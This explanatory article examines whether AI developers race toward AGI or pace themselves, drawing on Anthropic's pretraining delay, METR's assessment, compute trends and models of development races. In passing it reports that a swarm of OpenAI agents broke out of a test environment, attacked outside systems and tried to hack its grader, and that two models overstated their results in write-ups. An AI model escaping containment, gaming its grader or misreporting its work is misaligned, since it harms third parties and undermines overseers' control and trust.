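# Do AI developers build AGI as fast as they can, or wait until they are ready?

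## What racing and waiting would mean

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as capable people. Several companies are trying to build it. Their speed depends partly on what researchers know how to do, partly on how many chips and how much money each company has, and otherwise on how fast the companies choose to go. Critics say the companies are in an all-out race. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, one of the leading developers, disagrees. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he writes that his company has often given up revenue or much of its lead for the sake of its mission.

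Events in late 2026 give some support to both readings. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that on 30 November Amodei proposed laws to slow AI development, and two founders of OpenAI, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, asked for shared limits on how capable AI may become. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that earlier that month METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before. A company can slow down and speed up in the same month because "speed" covers several different things.

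### The developers

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. The leading American ones are OpenAI (ChatGPT and the GPT models), Anthropic (Claude) and Google DeepMind (Gemini). Meta and Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX, also train large models. The best-known Chinese developers are DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot (Kimi). Anthropic has disclosed more about its pace than the others have, so much of the evidence is about Anthropic.

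Microsoft and Amazon are harder to classify. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, points out that each has invested heavily in both OpenAI and Anthropic and still seems to be trying to build its own frontier models. Yet their chief executives have said publicly that they can accept others taking the lead.

### From research to release

A developer starts work on a new model by running small experiments to find better training methods, data or designs. It then commits thousands of chips to pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text and other data. Pretraining produces the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds, so anyone who steals the weights has the model.

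A newly pretrained model can continue a document but makes a poor assistant, so developers train it further. They show it examples of good answers and then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks such as fixing a faulty program, and training strengthens whatever led to a good score. Much of the work on alignment, which means getting a model to behave as its developers intend, also happens at this stage.

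Testing is supposed to come next. Testers measure the model's capabilities (what it can do, as distinct from how safely or reliably it does it) and look for dangerous ones. Most frontier developers have a safety framework, a published policy on which tests and safeguards the company requires before it trains or uses more capable models. After testing, the company can use the model for its own work (internal deployment) or give people outside the company access to it (release). A limited release is for selected users, and a general release is for all customers.

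In practice the stages overlap. Staff may use an early version of a model while others are still training and testing it, and a pretraining team keeps working while its last model is being tested.

Internal deployment affects the pace of AI development more than it once did, because AI research is largely writing code and running experiments. In four years, models went from struggling to write one sensible line of a program to writing most of the leading companies' software, according to Amodei in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. When models help to build more capable models, which then do the same, the process is called recursive self-improvement. A developer that wanted to slow this loop could impose a waiting period, a fixed time after training during which nobody may use a new model to make later ones more capable. Gangwar (2026) reported in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model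 by at least six weeks* that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day waiting period.

### Four speeds

The question of whether developers build AGI "as fast as they can" runs together four speeds.

The scientific limit is the fastest progress that current knowledge would allow if money, chips and staff were unlimited. No company works at this speed. The resource limit is lower, because it is the fastest progress a developer can make with the money, chips, electricity and staff it has. The speed of development is the rate at which the capabilities of the developer's best model grow, even if that model is secret. This speed is at or below the resource limit. The speed of release is the rate at which the public gets access to better models.

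A company is racing if it develops AGI nearly as fast as its resources allow. It is holding back if it could go faster but has decided not to. Slow progress alone doesn't show that a company is doing either, since a company short of chips may be going as fast as it can.

Companies also work hard to raise their resource limit. Anthropic raised $81 billion when it listed on the stock market on 19 November 2026, and eleven days later Amodei announced that it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). The money raises the limit, while the delay keeps the company somewhat below it. Such a company can move more slowly than it could and still much faster than it did a year ago. This explains most of what was puzzling about that month's events, because METR compared Anthropic's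 pace with its own past pace, while Amodei compared it with the pace that would otherwise have been possible.

The companies call a deliberate gap of this kind "pacing", which means slowing the growth of capabilities, without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up. Jasmine Wang coined the term while at OpenAI, according to *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter that Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote after the company fired them. The term spread through a July 2026 petition signed by 1,134 staff of AI companies, which Stan covers in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (2026). Amodei adopted it in September, and wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

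Release dates are a poor guide to how fast a company is developing AI, though they are what outsiders can see. Suppose a company finishes a model, A, on 1 January and decides not to sell it until 1 July. On 2 January its engineers start using A to write code and plan experiments, and its data centres start pretraining a successor, B, which is trained and tested by 1 July. The company would have finished B on the same date if it had released A in January, so the delay did not slow development. It may even have sped development up by a few days, because chips that would have served A to customers were free for research. When customers first get A, the company already has a model one generation ahead.

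The delay does cost the company six months of sales. If it needed that income to buy chips for the model after B, the late release would eventually lower its resource limit and slow development after all. The slowdown would come much later for a company with plenty of cash than for one that depends on its sales.

A developer can also delay development while continuing to sell its products. Anthropic's pretraining delay left its current products on sale, as Rojas (2026) noted in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, so customers would have had little way of noticing the delay if Amodei had said nothing. The company had separately paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Eadicicco (2026) in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The pretraining delay directly affects development, whereas the release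 pause alone might not, though news stories tend to treat the two as one slowdown.

### What "ready" can mean

"Until they are ready" is as unclear as "as fast as they can". In the most ordinary sense, which is commercial, a model is ready when it works well enough and runs cheaply enough for people to pay for it. Software companies generally wait for this, so a delay for this reason isn't evidence of caution.

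In a second sense, a model is ready when its safeguards against misuse have held up against testers who tried to get its help with, say, a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Alignment is a separate matter, because a model that refused every criminal could still pursue aims its developers never gave it. Amodei separates the two risks in his November essay. He says misuse depends on the safeguards and how developers test them, and loss of control depends on how carefully they train the model, how well they can see what it is doing internally, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong.

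Even a well-aligned model might not be acceptable to society. Altman and Brockman wrote in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that keeping people in control is a reason both to keep building AI and to limit how capable superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) becomes relative to people. VandeHei and Allen quote their warning that perfectly aligned AI might still be beyond human control. If that is right, no laboratory test could show that such a system was ready, because the objection is to its power. Amodei wants more time for the public to deliberate about how society uses the technology.

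These meanings apply at different points in a model's life. Commercial readiness and most kinds of misuse concern release, but poor alignment can do harm as soon as staff let a model act on a computer. In 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) broke out of a test environment, attacked systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and tried to hack the program that was grading them. Holding back their release would not have prevented any of this. Theft is also a danger as soon as the weights exist, which is why Amodei gave better security for the weights as one of the two main reasons for delaying pretraining.

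Staff at the companies also disagree about where to stop. VandeHei and Allen cite reporting that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic think their most powerful internal models can no longer be safely released, and that some want to stop training new ones. Employees who object only to release could accept the arrangement in the invented example above, but those who want to stop training could not.

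A developer that judges its own readiness has a stake in the answer. Amodei's version of pacing requires outside evaluators to confirm that a company has taken enough time.

### A race without a finish line

AI companies do not agree on what AGI is, which makes it hard to tell from their behavior whether they are racing or waiting as they approach it. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a series of levels, from "emerging" to "superhuman", with no single threshold. Amodei has preferred the term "powerful AI", which he described in 2024 as smarter than a Nobel laureate in most relevant fields and able to work alone for days or weeks. A system that could design drugs and prove theorems, but could not be trusted with routine accounting, would come close to Amodei's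 description and fall well short of OpenAI's.

A promise to be careful "before AGI" has no clear trigger, and a company can announce or deny that AGI has arrived, depending on what suits its contracts and investors. Siegler lists AGI, recursive self-improvement, talent, the best models, and the models that merely score best on tests among the things companies might be racing towards. A developer could lead on one of these while trailing on another.

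Recursive self-improvement further weakens the idea of a finish line. A model could speed up AI research without being good at most other work, so caution might matter most before any model meets any definition of AGI. This is probably why recent proposals for slowing down refer to particular capabilities. Amodei's proposal would block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

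### What each account predicts

A company might neither race nor wait, but simply build whatever it can fund and sell, without any real policy on AGI. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, describes the industry roughly this way, as a contest "to win market share and attract investor cash". Companies in such a contest are racing in a sense, but their speed depends on customers and shareholders, and they would slow down if those groups lost interest. Microsoft's and Amazon's willingness to let others lead fits this account better than a race to AGI.

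The three accounts predict different behaviour in the same situation:

| Situation | Racing to AGI | Waiting until ready | Building what it can fund and sell |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company has spare chips | Trains a more capable model | Leaves them idle or gives them to safety work | Serves more customers |
| It finishes a strong model | Puts it to work on AI research at once | Keeps it out of research, as well as off the market, until it passes | Sells it as soon as it will earn money |
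| A safety test goes badly | Looks for a fix while training continues | Stops before the next stage | Fixes what would worry buyers or regulators |
| A rival pauses | Takes the lead | Keeps to its own conditions | Goes after the rival's customers |
| Demand falls | Trains on for as long as the money lasts | Does not change its conditions | Cuts back |

The table does not include developers' motives. A developer might race because its leaders believe the world is safer if they build AGI first, and to outsiders it would look much like one racing for profit. Amodei rejects that reasoning for Anthropic, saying that its "Race to the Top" means setting an example that others copy. But he concedes that the example has more influence when the company is ahead, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

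Real companies will mix these patterns, and a single event often fits more than one column. In August 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI were both holding models back, Siegler listed possible reasons: the companies wanted to shut out competitors, wanted to limit spending as they prepared to go public, had run out of computing capacity, or were alarmed by what their models could do. Anthropic's pretraining delay drew similar doubts. One reader commenting on StanislavKrym's (2026) *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, a post on the forum LessWrong, asked whether the company had just finished pretraining some models and would now use the same computing power for their later training, as it would have done anyway.

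A condition that a company states in advance is stronger evidence against such doubts than a reason it gives afterwards, and a delay that grows when the company misses the condition is stronger still. Amodei has said that Anthropic will extend its delay if it is not satisfied with progress on safety by January, which gives outsiders something to check. The evidence is also stronger if the restraint covers internal use and if outsiders can look at the company's records, though they may not be able to tell others much. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers go faster.

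Chips are the hardest part to judge from outside. A developer that has decided to wait may release the same models on the same dates as one that has run out of computing power, and outsiders can't tell them apart without estimating how fast each could have gone.

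## What limits how fast AI can be built

How fast a developer could build AI depends on a few inputs. The largest is training compute, the total number of calculations that chips perform while training a model. Better algorithms let a model reach the same ability with fewer calculations. Developers also need data: text for pretraining and, for reinforcement learning, tasks with answers that software can check. To find better algorithms and data, they run experiments, which also use chips, and employ researchers to design them and interpret the results.

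### How computing power and algorithms multiply

Researchers often combine these inputs into one quantity, effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the training methods. If a new method halves the calculations needed for a given result, a developer with the same chips effectively has twice the computing power. Anthropic has sometimes called such discoveries "compute multipliers", according to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). *AI software progress*, by the research group Epoch AI, uses the category broadly to include better data and training techniques.

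The training compute of frontier language models has grown about 5× a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a set of estimates updated in November 2026. Estimates of efficiency are rougher, and *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three. Epoch AI found that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months, which works out at 2.8× a year. Gundlach and colleagues put the gain at around 3× a year, and Amodei guessed about 4× in 2025. With 3× as a middle figure, the sums look like this:

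| | Training compute | Efficiency | Effective compute | Effective compute if training compute stays at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| After one year | 5 | 3 | 15 | 3 |
| After two years | 25 | 9 | 225 | 9 |

The true yearly figure could be from about 11× to 24×, since Epoch AI gives a range of 4× to 6× for training compute alone. The last column is more useful for judging a slowdown. A developer that stopped adding chips would need about two and a half years to make the 15× gain it would otherwise make in one. It would probably need longer, because finding better methods also takes chips and some methods help only in large models.

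Capabilities do not rise in proportion to effective compute. Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 in September 2026. As effective compute multiplies, the best score rises by a roughly steady number of points a year. It rose about 6 points a year until September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. It has risen about 14 points a year since. Epoch AI's trend for training compute has no matching jump, so the change of method seems to have more than doubled the pace on this index.

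### What money can buy, and what takes time

Large technology companies are spending heavily to raise their resource limits. *Fortune*, in *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026), put planned capital spending for 2026 at about $220 billion for Amazon, up to $205 billion for Alphabet, about $170 billion for Microsoft and up to $145 billion for Meta. Those plans total up to $740 billion. The four companies spent about $410 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware.

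Developers need much of the increase in spending just to keep their compute growing at the same rate. Epoch AI estimates that a dollar spent on AI chips buys 49% more performance each year. A developer that wants five times the compute within a year must therefore spend about 3.4 times as much, which is close to Epoch AI's separate estimate that training costs grow 3.5× a year. No company can more than triple its budget every year for long without new income or new investors.

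The supply of chips also limits how fast AI can be built. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5× a year since 2024, down from roughly 6× in 2023. One developer can outbid the others, but together they can't buy more chips than factories produce. Because the largest training runs have grown about twice as fast as the supply of chips, they use a rising share of the world's computing power (or run for longer). Once that share stops rising, training compute can grow only as fast as supply, and the yearly gain in effective compute would fall from 15× to about 7.5×. Epoch AI expects present trends to last through 2030, so it evidently thinks the share can keep rising until then.

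Buildings and electricity take even longer. A data centre that draws a gigawatt, about as much as a million American homes, takes about 2.1 years to build. The largest data centre that Epoch AI knows of, Colossus 2 in Memphis, belongs to xAI's parent company and has the computing power of 1.5 million Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip. Meta's Hyperion should reach the equivalent of 3.7 million by January 2028. If Anthropic spent the money from its November 2026 stock listing on a new gigawatt site, the site would open around the end of 2028. Until then, the company would have to rent computing power that others had already built.

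Developers can shorten some of this wait by spending more. xAI says it built the first Colossus, with 100,000 chips, in 122 days in 2024. It moved into an empty factory and brought in gas turbines to supply power that the local grid could not yet deliver. Most developers can't find a suitable factory for every expansion, but the case suggests that the average construction time is not a fixed limit.

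The training run also takes time. More chips shorten it only up to a point, because each update to the model's weights builds on the one before. The largest run for which Epoch AI lists an estimate, xAI's Grok 4, took about 5×10²⁶ calculations. If an H100 performs about 10¹⁵ calculations a second and a training run gets 40% of that, Colossus 2 could repeat the run in about ten days. Newer runs may well be larger, but at the biggest sites the length of a run is probably now partly the developer's choice.

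Developers have a reason not to make training runs very long, because a run that starts later can use better methods and more chips. Suppose methods improve 3× a year and the supply of chips grows 2.5×, so that a run starting a year later gets 7.5 times as much effective compute per day. A run that lasts *d* years and must finish by a fixed date has to start *d* years before it, with the methods and chips available then. Its total effective compute is therefore proportional to *d* ÷ 7.5^*d*, which is greatest when *d* is about half a year. *The Longest Training Run* (Sevilla et al., 2022) made this argument and, assuming slower growth, found a maximum length of 14 to 15 months. A developer may therefore sensibly wait before starting a run just to finish with a better model, which looks like caution from outside.

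### Chip controls

US export rules partly determine how much computing power Chinese developers can use. The rules kept the best Nvidia chips out of China, but companies there could rent the same chips in data centres abroad. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The law firm Morrison Foerster explains this rule in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

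Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses that access entirely, according to unnamed sources in *The Business Times*' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). This is a forecast by a company with an interest in the rule, but it is roughly consistent with the table above, which implies that a developer with no new chips would take about two and a half times as long to make the same progress. If Moonshot does slow down in 2027, the rule may be enough to explain it.

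### Has anyone run at the scientific limit?

No developer has unlimited chips. To judge whether developers build AGI as fast as they can, we can check whether they left known methods unused when they had the resources to scale them up. The years after 2017 are a good test.

The Google paper *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani et al., June 2017) introduced the transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models since. Training the paper's larger translation model took about 2×10¹⁹ calculations. In May 2020 OpenAI announced GPT-3, which used a version of the same design and took about 3×10²³, some 14,000 times as many. Training compute therefore grew about 24× a year between the two models, compared with 5× a year since. It could grow that fast only because the early transformers used far less compute than their makers could afford.

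OpenAI trained GPT-3 on Nvidia's V100 chip, which came out in 2017, so the hardware existed to build it sooner. Training it on a thousand V100s running at a quarter of their rated speed would have taken about four months and cost several million dollars. By the estimates in OpenAI's *AI and Compute* (Amodei and Hernandez, 2018), Google DeepMind had already used about half as much compute to train AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go.

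Until about 2020, AI developers lacked a good reason to train much larger models. OpenAI's GPT-2, released in February 2019, was an early sign that larger language models gained abilities nobody had trained them for. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan et al., January 2020) then showed that a model's errors fall predictably as its size, data and compute grow. Before that, developers could not reliably predict how much they would gain from a training run a hundred times larger than the last. The software for spreading one model over many chips was also immature until about 2019.

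A determined developer could probably have built something like GPT-3 a year earlier, though building it two years earlier would have required a large bet on very little evidence. So developers did move more slowly than the science allowed, mainly because they doubted that bigger models would be worth the money. Reasoning models may also have come later than they could have, since researchers had known for at least two years that models do better when they write out their steps.

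There is probably less slack of this kind now, because everyone in the industry believes in scale and budgets for it. But nobody can rule out that a published paper already describes a cheap, neglected method, so the scientific limit can't be known until someone beats the current pace.

### Research or customers

A developer's chips can train new models, run experiments or answer customers' questions. Epoch AI's *Most of OpenAI's 2024 compute went to experiments* (2025) estimates that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing power in 2024, with about $5 billion going to research and training and $2 billion to serving users. Most of the research and training money paid for experiments, trial runs and models that were never released, rather than the final training runs of models that were.

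The size of a company's largest training run is a poor measure of its effort. A developer could speed up research without buying more chips by serving fewer customers, but it would lose income that pays for later chips. It could also slow its research by giving more chips to customers, and outsiders couldn't easily tell that from a response to strong demand.

The split has become harder to define since 2024, because researchers now use finished models heavily. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports from OpenAI's figures that AI agents cost up to $23,000 a day for the researchers who use them most. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that capacity for running agents grew 4.6× in a year while computing capacity grew 2.6×. A given amount of computing power could therefore support about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year before.

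### How much AI speeds up AI research

All these estimates assume that researchers are people. If models do a growing part of the work, research labour can increase much faster than any company could hire, which would raise the resource limit even without new chips. The best evidence on this comes from METR, whose assessment of Anthropic found the doubling of pace mentioned earlier.

METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. It interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing data. METR called its access to Anthropic unprecedented, so it had no comparable evidence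 on OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI or the Chinese developers.

METR's access was limited. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic could turn down individual requests, and that METR neither asked for nor got the chance to try unreleased models itself. METR controlled its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public. METR was allowed to say where a redaction mattered to its findings, and did. It acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

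METR based its main public estimate on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, including scores for models that Anthropic never released. It estimated that scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable assumptions, such as those about how the difficulty of test questions is distributed, gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and most fitted the data about equally well. Most of the METR team settled on a rough doubling, but the team would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3.

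This result depends partly on the unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the estimate was about 1.7 before METR added the latest of them. With public models alone, one could still argue that there was a single jump, at Claude Mythos, and no lasting change in the trend.

The ratio falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Bot Mutiny reports that METR offered two possible explanations for the gap. Earlier scores may have understated Anthropic's models, or other companies may tune theirs more closely to the tests. Anthropic also had a fairly slow stretch before late 2025, which would make its later progress look faster by comparison. Neither problem eliminates the acceleration, but 1.9 is an estimate for one company that may have been catching up, so it should be treated as the upper part of a plausible range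 for the industry.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, while other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. The 80% is a subjective judgment, and Anthropic's staff did not agree on the figure. One thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) translates METR's guesses into a speed-up of about 1.7× due to AI alone, which matches 80% of a doubling (2^0.8 ≈ 1.7).

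In informal polls on the company's chat system, staff reported far larger gains in their own work, saying that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Anthropic's engineers were also producing eight times as much code by the second quarter of 2026, though Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

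A 12-fold gain for each person and a twofold gain for the company may be compatible, as Cotra argues. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. The argument has three steps:

- Researchers improve only the efficiency half of effective compute. For the total to grow twice as fast while training compute keeps its old pace, efficiency must grow perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast. (With the 5× and 3× used above, it would have to be about 3.5 times.)
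- Finding better methods takes both labour and chips for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally, the rate of discovery rises with the square root of labour, so a 2- to 3-fold increase in discovery needs 4 to 9 times the labour.
- Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. After several months at the higher pace, the gain in labour has to be larger still, maybe 10-fold.

The close match between 10 and 12 shouldn't count for much, since Cotra chose round assumptions and the polls were casual. It is safer to conclude that if chips for experiments are scarce, even an enormous gain in labour produces a modest gain in speed. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) similarly cautions that although OpenAI's researchers write more code and run more experiments, overall progress probably won't keep up with those measures because research has many other bottlenecks.

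Outsiders are least able to judge whether those bottlenecks will stop the acceleration. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of them. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR saw nothing obvious that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

Anthropic's public estimate was lower. In August it said that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version of the August document had a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought more likely too high than too low, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's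 early warning threshold.

### What the models can and cannot do

METR also measures models without relying on a company's records. It times skilled people on a set of software, machine-learning and security tasks, has a model attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to how long the tasks take people. The model's time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

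The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the best public models reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that the horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate it grows tenfold in a year.

METR's estimate of how fast AI time horizons double is more reliable than its estimates of the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis to include uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time always changed by less than 10%, but the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI, while difficulty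 rises steadily for longer tasks. A doubling today therefore represents a bigger gain in ability than a doubling at the 10-minute mark did.

Long time horizons on well-defined tasks don't translate directly to work inside a company. Udinmwen reports that OpenAI's agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help and failed 75% of complex coding tasks related to running trained models. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) found that horizons extrapolated from the METR chart, at an 80% success rate, were 33 times longer than the horizon from OpenAI's internal data and 41 times longer than the one from Google's. We should expect some gap, because METR times people who are new to a task, and an employee who knows the project would finish sooner. But a gap this large is a good reason not to equate a 27-hour horizon with three days of a researcher's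 job.

Judgment is AI models' clearest weakness. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Epoch AI also found that AI progress has sped up mainly on measures of programming and mathematics, where software can check the answers and reinforcement learning works best.

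Epoch AI tested this question most directly in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026). It asked models to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently developed and the models had not seen, and it paid for thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the human method, so their results are little evidence of whether AI can invent one.

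This result covers one method and a handful of models, and it doesn't contradict METR's finding. One Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more. Models can speed up research a lot this way while people still supply most of the best ideas. But every extra experiment needs chips, so for now faster researchers make computing power scarcer inside a company.

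## Why a rival can shorten the wait

A developer with a finished model can deploy it now, or hold it back and work on making it safer. How long it should wait depends on how fast that work lowers the risk, how much the developer minds delay, and whether someone else might deploy first. A small calculation shows how strongly a rival can affect the wait. The numbers are invented, so they illustrate the mechanism and are not estimates for real companies.

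### One developer, then two

Suppose a launch (any use of the model, inside or outside the company) either succeeds, which is worth 1 to the developer, or ends in disaster, which is worth 0. The risk of disaster, *p*, starts at 50%. While the developer waits, the risk falls at a rate *k* of 0.7 a year, so it halves about once a year. The developer discounts the future at a rate *r* of 0.1 a year, so success next year is worth about 10% less than success today.

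Waiting a little longer raises the chance of success at the rate *kp*. It also costs the developer *r*(1 − *p*), because the expected payoff of 1 − *p* arrives later. While the risk is high, waiting pays. The developer should launch once the gain has shrunk to the size of the cost:

*kp* = *r*(1 − *p*), which gives *p* = *r* ÷ (*k* + *r*)

With these numbers, the developer launches when the risk falls to 0.1 ÷ 0.8, or 12.5%. The risk starts at 50% and must halve twice to get there, so the developer waits about two years.

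Now add a rival that might launch at any moment, at an average rate of λ times a year, and assume that the developer gets nothing if the rival goes first. The developer can now lose its whole expected payoff by waiting, and it loses it at the rate λ. The rival therefore has the same effect as extra impatience, and *r* + λ takes the place of *r*:

*p* = (*r* + λ) ÷ (*k* + *r* + λ)

If λ is 1, the rival will take a year on average, and the developer is willing to launch at any risk below 61%. The risk starts at 50%, so the developer launches at once.

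| Average time until the rival launches | λ | Risk at which the developer launches | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rival | 0 | 12.5% | 2 years |
| 5 years | 0.2 | 30% | 9 months |
| 20 months | 0.6 | 50% | None |
| 1 year | 1 | 61% | None |

Even a rival that is probably five years away cuts the wait by more than half.

The harshest assumption here is that a rival's win is worth nothing to the developer. If it is worth *v* on average, the numerator becomes *r* + λ(1 − *v*). With λ at 1 and *v* at 0.5, the developer launches at a risk of 33%, after about seven months. A rival shortens the wait only if the developer minds losing. With *v* at 1 it doesn't mind, and it waits about three years, longer than it would without a rival, because the rival may win in the meantime.

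### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models an AI race in which developers' choices depend on how much they mind losing. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds AI first, so a less capable team can win by taking fewer precautions. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

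A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its "enmity" towards the others. A team with no enmity doesn't care who succeeds. At an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Take two teams that know each other's capability, and suppose the leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety *s*. The follower can win only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, and winning would then be worth about *s* − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The follower will overtake if

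*s* − Δ > *s*(1 − *e*), or in other words if *s* > Δ ÷ *e*

The leader wants to win as safely as possible, so it chooses the highest safety level that doesn't tempt the follower. That level is the lead divided by the enmity, or 1 if the lead is larger than the enmity.

The follower never wins in this model, but the closer it is, the lower the safety level the leader chooses. With an enmity of 0.5, a leader with a lead of 0.1 can choose a safety level of only 0.2, so the chance of disaster is 80%. With a lead of 0.4, it can choose 0.8, and the chance falls to 20%. If the leader with the smaller lead tried a safety level of 0.3, the follower could win with a level just under 0.2. That would be worth almost 0.2 to the follower, more than the 0.15 it would get from losing.

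The model fixes capabilities from the start, so it leaves out the drawback that Amodei concedes, which is that being ahead speeds up the whole field. This weakens what looks like a good argument for careful companies to get as far ahead as they can.

Armstrong and colleagues also varied the number of teams and what they know. They drew each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. When μ is large, skill matters more than risk-taking. With μ and enmity both at 0.5, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

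| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| No team's capability, not even its own | 50% | 80% |
| Only its own capability | 78% | 86% |
| Every team's capability | 67% | 83% |

More teams usually increase the risk. A team with many competitors would probably lose anyway, so it gives up little by being reckless, and the best two teams also tend to be closer in capability. But more teams can lower the risk when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams take risks, and the best of five teams is rarely weak. With μ at 6, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 2.1% to 0.5%.

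The more surprising finding is that it is always safest for teams not to know where they stand. Without that knowledge, a team can't tell whether cutting safety would change the result, as it could if it knew a rival was right behind it.

This model does not show that AI companies should hide their progress, because its teams choose once and cannot react to each other. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let two firms adjust their speed continuously and found that hidden progress makes restraint harder to sustain, because a firm that speeds up can build a larger lead before its rival notices. Real companies watch and respond to each other, so their result probably applies better to them.

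### What patent races add

Economists studied races like this long before anyone applied their work to AI. In Loury's *Market Structure and Innovation* (1979), identical firms each pay once for research, which gives each a constant chance *h* per year of making a discovery. The first to succeed takes the whole prize. The chances add up, so with *n* firms the discovery takes 1 ÷ *nh* years on average. Loury showed that when more firms compete, each spends less, yet the discovery comes sooner. One firm with an *h* of 0.2 would take five years on average. If four firms competed and each spent less, lowering its *h* to 0.15, the first discovery would take an average of 20 months.

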